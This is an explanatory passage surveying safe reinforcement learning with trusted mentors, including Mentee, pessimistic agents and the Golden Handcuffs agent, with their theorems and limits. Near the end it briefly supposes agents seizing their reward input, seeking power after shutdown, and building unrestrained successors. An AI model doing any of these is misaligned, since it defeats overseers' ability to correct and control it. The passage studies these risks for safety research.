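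Lowering $\lambda$ makes rare good responses easier to reach, but also rare harmful ones that the reward model overrates. The divergence is the same for both, so only better information about reward and harm can distinguish them. Cohen and colleagues accept that their own remedy has a related drawback, since any constraint strict enough to prevent radically inhuman behaviour may also limit superhuman performance.

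Staying close to the reference can be unsafe if the reference breaks the constraints. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constraint-mismatched Policies* proposes an algorithm, SPACE, for this case. It cycles through a step that raises return, a step that moves the policy towards the reference, and a projection onto the policies that meet the constraints. The reference can guide early learning, but the projection moves the policy away from it where it conflicts with the constraints. SPACE also adjusts how close the policy must stay to the reference as learning proceeds, so an unhelpful reference doesn't limit the policy permanently.

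SPACE is designed to meet a safety limit rather than to improve on the reference in both return and safety, so the learner may have to give up some of the reference's return to become safe.

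## Deferring to a trusted mentor in unfamiliar situations

A self-driving car can't make up for a crash by driving well afterwards. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) use a problem called Heaven or Hell to show why ordinary learning fails when such mistakes are possible. One of two actions leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. The learner can't tell which is which and gets only one attempt, so no algorithm can guarantee a good result.

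Conservative exploration in finite problems avoids this difficulty by assuming that episodes restart or that every state stays within reach. It also counts how often each action has occurred in each state. Outside a simulator, what happens next can depend on the whole history, so exactly the same state may never occur twice. Most counts would then stay at zero, and the confidence ranges would never narrow. A harm that nobody foresaw may also be missing from both the reward and the recorded cost.

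In this setting the reference policy is a mentor, a trusted person or program that can take over at any step. The mentor has to act safely but doesn't have to describe every possible disaster, or even recognise a dangerous plan when someone else proposes it.

### Why exploring everything ends in disaster

The history $h_{<t}$ contains every action, observation and reward before step $t$. The value $V_\mu^\pi(h_{<t})$ of policy $\pi$ in the true environment $\mu$ depends on this whole history rather than a single state, and is multiplied by $1-\gamma$ to put it on the same scale as a single reward.

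An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment that a computer could simulate, its value eventually approaches the best value still achievable from its current history. This is a weak requirement. An agent stuck in a trap meets it, because no other policy would do better from inside the trap. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that even this much exploration is dangerous:

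1. Suppose the agent tries some course of action only five times.
2. Some possible environment matches everything the agent has seen, but would give the highest reward forever after a sixth attempt.
3. An agent that is optimal in every environment has to make the sixth attempt, and then a seventh for the same reason. It therefore repeats every course of action without end, as long as the opportunity keeps recurring.
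4. If each attempt has at least some fixed chance of destroying the agent, one of them eventually will. With a chance of 1%, the agent has less than a 1% chance of surviving 500 attempts.

The proof shows that if the true environment doesn't offer nearly perfect rewards forever, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible. The agent therefore either destroys itself or loses the ability to do so, which the paper calls incapacitation. As a child, one of the three researchers wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested the idea, so he could never rule out that he was missing a great opportunity.

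An agent that maximises expected reward under its beliefs can avoid this result, because it may decide that further experiments aren't worth the risk. But it may then never discover good strategies that a mentor already knows.

### Leaving exploration to the mentor

Mentee, the agent that Cohen and colleagues propose, follows its own best plan except when it hands control to the mentor to learn from it. The probability of a handover rises with how much information Mentee expects to gain by watching the mentor for the next several steps. Because Mentee starts with finite uncertainty, it has only a finite amount to learn, so the probability of a handover falls towards zero. By the time handovers are rare, Mentee can accurately predict how much reward the mentor's policy would get. If that policy were better than its own, Mentee would switch to it, so it eventually performs at least as well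 as the mentor.

In one experiment, Mentee moved around a grid of 100 squares containing reward dispensers and traps. An agent that entered a trap received a reward of −30 at every step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than its mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. The mentor chose about 7% of Mentee's actions. Mentee thus improved on a safe but unskilled reference policy without having to fall into traps to learn where they were.

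Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Mentee's safety guarantee covers only its exploration. When Mentee follows its own plan, it may wrongly assume that a new situation resembles familiar ones and end up in a disaster.

### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, make the plan itself cautious. Their agent keeps a probability for each of many world-models, which are possible descriptions of how its environment works. It takes the most probable ones until together they cover more than a fraction $\beta$ of its belief, such as 95%. It then looks for the policy with the best worst case among them:

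$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\nu\in\mathcal M_t^\beta} V_\nu^\pi(h_{<t}).$$

To decide whether to defer, the agent randomly draws a world-model and a model of the mentor from its beliefs, and calculates what that mentor would earn in that world. It defers if the mentor's value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount. It also defers if its worst-case value is zero. Real rewards are always above zero, so a value of zero means every plan looks disastrous in some plausible world.

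Let $E$ be an event that has never happened, and let $\mu_E$ be a world that behaves exactly like the true one until $E$ happens and then gives zero reward forever. No observation made before $E$ can distinguish the two worlds, so if $\beta$ is close enough to 1, $\mu_E$ stays among the agent's plausible models. Any action that would cause $E$ then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses something else or defers. Nobody has to describe $E$ to the agent or even know that it is possible.

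The probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time is at least

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)},$$

where $w(\mu)$ is the initial probability of the true world and $c_E$ is the probability of $\mu_E$ relative to it. If both numbers are one in a thousand, the user has to set $1-\beta$ at one in 100 million to keep the chance of failure at 1%. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, which would raise the probability of the true world before the agent starts.

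They also prove that the agent's value eventually at least matches the mentor's and that deferral becomes vanishingly rare, but they give no rate for either. The agent can do better than its mentor. In their example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose heads or tails, and heads earns 1 point while tails earns half a point. In the long run, the agent chooses heads more than half the time, however cautious it is.

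### The Golden Handcuffs agent

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) obtains similar behaviour from an agent that maximises ordinary expected reward. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent initially believes they could be as low as $-L$, for some large $L$. After a long run of good rewards, it sees little to gain from a new scheme and a great deal to lose.

The agent's initial beliefs cover every environment that a computer program could generate, with a weight that halves for each extra bit in the program. Let $V_\xi^*$ be the highest value any policy could achieve on average under its current beliefs. At each step, the agent does the following:

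1. If a mentor has control for a set number of steps, let the mentor continue.
2. Otherwise calculate $V_\xi^*$. If it is −1 or lower, let a mentor choose this action.
3. With probability $t^{-1/3}$, give a randomly chosen mentor control for $\ln t/[6(1-\gamma)]$ steps. This is a rollout.
4. If neither rule applies, take the action with the highest expected value.

If the agent assigns probability $p$ to receiving $-L$ forever, its value is at most $1-(L+1)p$. With $L=999$, a probability of 0.2% lowers this bound to −1, so the agent hands over control even if it is 99.8% sure of perfect rewards.

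The threshold keeps the optimising policy out of situations that might be dangerous, and the rollouts expose the agent to strategies it wouldn't have tried. Over time, rollouts become less frequent but longer. The table illustrates this schedule for $\gamma=0.99$ if the threshold is never reached.

| Step | Chance of starting a rollout | Length of a rollout | Share of steps under a mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
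| 1,000 | 10% | 115 | 93% |
| 1 million | 1% | 230 | 70% |
| 1 billion | 0.1% | 345 | 26% |
| 1 trillion | 0.01% | 461 | 4% |

The share does fall towards zero, but an agent that acts once a second would take about 30 years to reach a billion steps.

If real rewards are never negative, the expected number of handovers the threshold adds is at most $\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\ln\frac{1}{w_\mu}$, however long the agent runs, where $w_\mu$ is the initial weight of the true environment. With $L=999$, $\gamma=0.99$ and an environment that takes 100 bits to describe, this is about 6.9 million handovers.

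### Catching up with the best mentor

The agent's shortfall at a given step is the best mentor's value minus the agent's own, both measured from the current history. The first theorem shows that, for any $\epsilon > 0$, the expected number of steps among the first $T$ with a shortfall of at least $\epsilon$ grows more slowly than $T^{2/3+\epsilon}$. For small $\epsilon$ this regret is sublinear, so the share of steps on which the agent is at least $\epsilon$ worse than its best mentor shrinks towards zero. The best mentor can change with the history, so an agent with several specialised mentors is held to a higher standard than the performance of any one of them.

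The guarantee is uninformative for a very long time. The theorem bounds the sum of the squared shortfalls, which can't exceed $T$ anyway because each shortfall is at most 1. With the same numbers as before and a single mentor, the bound exceeds $T$ until about $2\times10^{25}$ steps. Doubling $L$ multiplies this time by about 64. The agent may catch up much sooner in practice, but the theorem doesn't show that it will.

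Comparing the agent with the mentor only from the current history onward also leaves out earlier damage. Plaut and colleagues criticise the guarantees of Cohen and Hutter and of Mentee for this, because an agent that has entered Hell counts as successful if no action would help. Ebtekar and Cohen's theorem makes the same kind of comparison, so an agent might permanently damage its equipment and still match a mentor who had to continue with the damaged equipment. Protection against such damage has to come from the safety theorem.

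### Which events the safety theorem covers

Let $K(E)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that can check whether the latest action has completed the event $E$. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if

$$L\ge 2^{K(E)+C},$$

then the optimising policy never causes $E$ until a mentor has done so. The constant $C$ is the same for every event.

As in the earlier proof, the agent's beliefs include worlds that behave normally until $E$ happens and then give the worst reward forever. A short program for $E$ makes these worlds simple too, so they have substantial weight, and no evidence can count against them until $E$ happens. If $L$ is large enough, they bring the value of causing $E$ down to −1 or lower. The optimising policy acts only when its best action is worth more than −1, so it can't choose the action that causes $E$. Unlike Cohen and Hutter's result, this one holds with certainty and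 doesn't depend on how complex the true environment is.

Suppose the agent controls a hospital's infusion pumps, and no mentor has ever set a rate above 500 millilitres per hour. A short program can check whether a command exceeds that rate, so with a large enough $L$ the agent will never be the first to exceed it. This holds as long as such a program exists, even if the designers never write it or think of the event.

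A series of ordinary doses might damage a patient's kidneys through an unusual interaction with her other drugs and her medical history. A program that checks for this could require a detailed model of the kidney, so even the shortest one might be far too long for the chosen $L$. If the total dose also reached a level never seen before, a short program could detect that, and the guarantee would apply. Otherwise, the theorem may not prevent the harmful combination.

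Each additional bit in an event's description doubles the required $L$. An $L$ of 999 covers only events for which $K(E)+C$ is less than 10 bits, which is too short for almost any useful description. For 100 bits, $L$ must be about $10^{30}$, and the guarantee on return then takes far longer to become informative.

A larger $L$ also protects against events that mentors have caused only a few times. If $L$ is 1,000 times the minimum for $E$, the optimising policy can't cause $E$ until mentors have caused it at least 36 times.

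The theory measures the novelty of a moment by its stopping complexity, the length of the shortest program that reads the history as it unfolds and halts at exactly that moment. This measure doesn't distinguish danger from other kinds of novelty. "Stop at step one million" is a very short program, so a sufficiently cautious agent would hand over control to the mentor at that step even if nothing unusual was happening.

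If the mentors are short programs, "an action that no mentor would take" is a simple event, and the agent never takes such an action. A penalty on divergence measured directly from a trusted policy would give the same protection. But a program that reproduces a human mentor's choices would be extremely long, so this version of the guarantee requires an enormous $L$ for human mentors.

### Precedent compared with lower cost

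The agent therefore meets a standard for both performance and safety. Its return eventually matches or exceeds what the best mentor would get from the situations the agent reaches, and its optimising policy causes no sufficiently simple event unless a mentor has caused it before. This differs from requiring at least the reference's return and at most its cost.

The precedent standard can be stricter than a limit on measured cost. In the corridor example, the robot's reference policy causes 2 collisions per 1,000 passages. A new policy that causes 1.5 would count as safer on that measure even if it sometimes blocked a fire exit, which the reference policy never does. The precedent standard rules out blocking the exit even if nobody records it as a cost, provided a short program can recognise it.

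The theorem's guarantee can also be much weaker. Suppose a mentor damages a nerve in one operation in 1,000. Once nerve damage has happened often enough to no longer be novel, the theorem doesn't rule out the agent causing it in one operation in 100 to earn a higher reward. "More than ten nerve injuries in the last 1,000 operations" is also a simple event, but the agent learns of an injury only after operating, so it hands control to a mentor only after the injuries have occurred.

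A mentor can also complete an event that the agent has made likely. Cohen and Hutter imagine an observer watching the choices in their coin example. If the mentor made every choice, the observer would probably never become 99% sure that the coin was biased. With the agent in charge, the observer is certain to reach that point eventually, however cautious the agent is. But their safety theorem implies that a very cautious agent will probably not make the choice that first convinces the observer. The mentor must usually make that choice, after the agent's earlier choices have brought the observer close to 99% certainty. So a mentor may be the first to cause an event that would hardly ever have happened under the mentor alone.

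With several mentors, the performance standard requires the agent to match the best mentor's return, but one careless mentor is enough to weaken the safety standard by creating a precedent for harm.

### Do the assumptions hold?

The theorem on return assumes that the agent's initial beliefs include the true environment, which is a mild assumption in theory because the universal set of programs is so broad. Ebtekar and Cohen's safety proof doesn't require this, but it does require the beliefs to include all the imagined worlds in which something new leads to disaster. A practical system with a narrower set of models might leave those worlds out, and could then judge an unprecedented action to be safe.

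No computer can run the Golden Handcuffs agent exactly, because its calculations range over all programs. Cohen and Hutter's method can restrict the protection to events that a program can check quickly, but the resulting algorithm would still be very slow. Ebtekar and Cohen point to research suggesting that neural networks succeed partly because they approximate this kind of reasoning, so a practical version might be possible. They report no experiments and say tests are needed to find out whether any value of $L$ gives an acceptable balance between safety and performance.

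The mentors have to be available at every step and safe in whatever situation they inherit. Ebtekar and Cohen recognise that the second condition needs study, because a mentor may take over after other policies have already made the situation worse. For example, a surgeon who takes over an operation may have no safe way to finish it if it was started in a way she would never have chosen.

Their agent also avoids new events that would be good. If a result requires more skill than any mentor has, the agent may never achieve it. More capable or adventurous mentors could help, if someone can verify that they are safe. Cohen and Hutter are more hopeful about improvement, arguing informally that an agent with $\beta=99\%$ could use any pattern that the evidence makes 99% certain, and that people often overlook such patterns.

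Cohen and Hutter also consider an agent that takes control of its own reward, for instance by seizing the keyboard an operator uses to enter it. A cautious agent would find it plausible that the reward really depends on the operator's satisfaction, so seizing the keyboard would have a low worst-case value. They present this as a motivation for pessimism rather than a proof.

Ebtekar and Cohen compare their Golden Handcuffs agent with an agent that plans as if its off switch will never work. That agent has no reason to protect the switch, but it may find that people treat it differently after pressing the switch, and seek power to avoid the consequences. The Golden Handcuffs agent similarly plans as if no mentor will ever take over. Ebtekar and Cohen expect it to be more robust because its own low estimate of value triggers the handover, so a mentor can step in when something unexpected goes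 wrong. But the Golden Handcuffs agent might build a successor without the same restraint, and a mentor who then took control of the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

### Using similarity to decide when to ask

Plaut and colleagues define unfamiliarity by distance instead of program length. Their agent asks for help when its current state is far from any in which it has seen the mentor act. They assume local generalisation, meaning that what the agent learns in one state is useful in similar states but becomes less reliable with distance. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) had used this assumption to show that an agent can avoid catastrophe, but left open whether it can also earn high rewards when some actions are irreversible.

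Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent can keep both its total regret and its number of requests for help growing more slowly than the number of steps. They compare the agent with a mentor who starts from the same state and then follows a separate path, so entering Hell adds to the agent's regret for as long as it stays there. The agent's record contains states, its own actions and the mentor's answers, but no rewards, so it can't exploit a mistake in the reward.

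Learning is slow when it takes many numbers to describe a state. With $n$ dimensions, regret grows roughly as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. With ten dimensions, halving the average regret per step would take about 4 million times as many steps. The designer also has to choose a measure of distance under which similar states call for similar actions. Two patients with nearly identical records may need opposite treatments because only one is allergic to a drug, and an agent that judged them similar would not ask the mentor for help.
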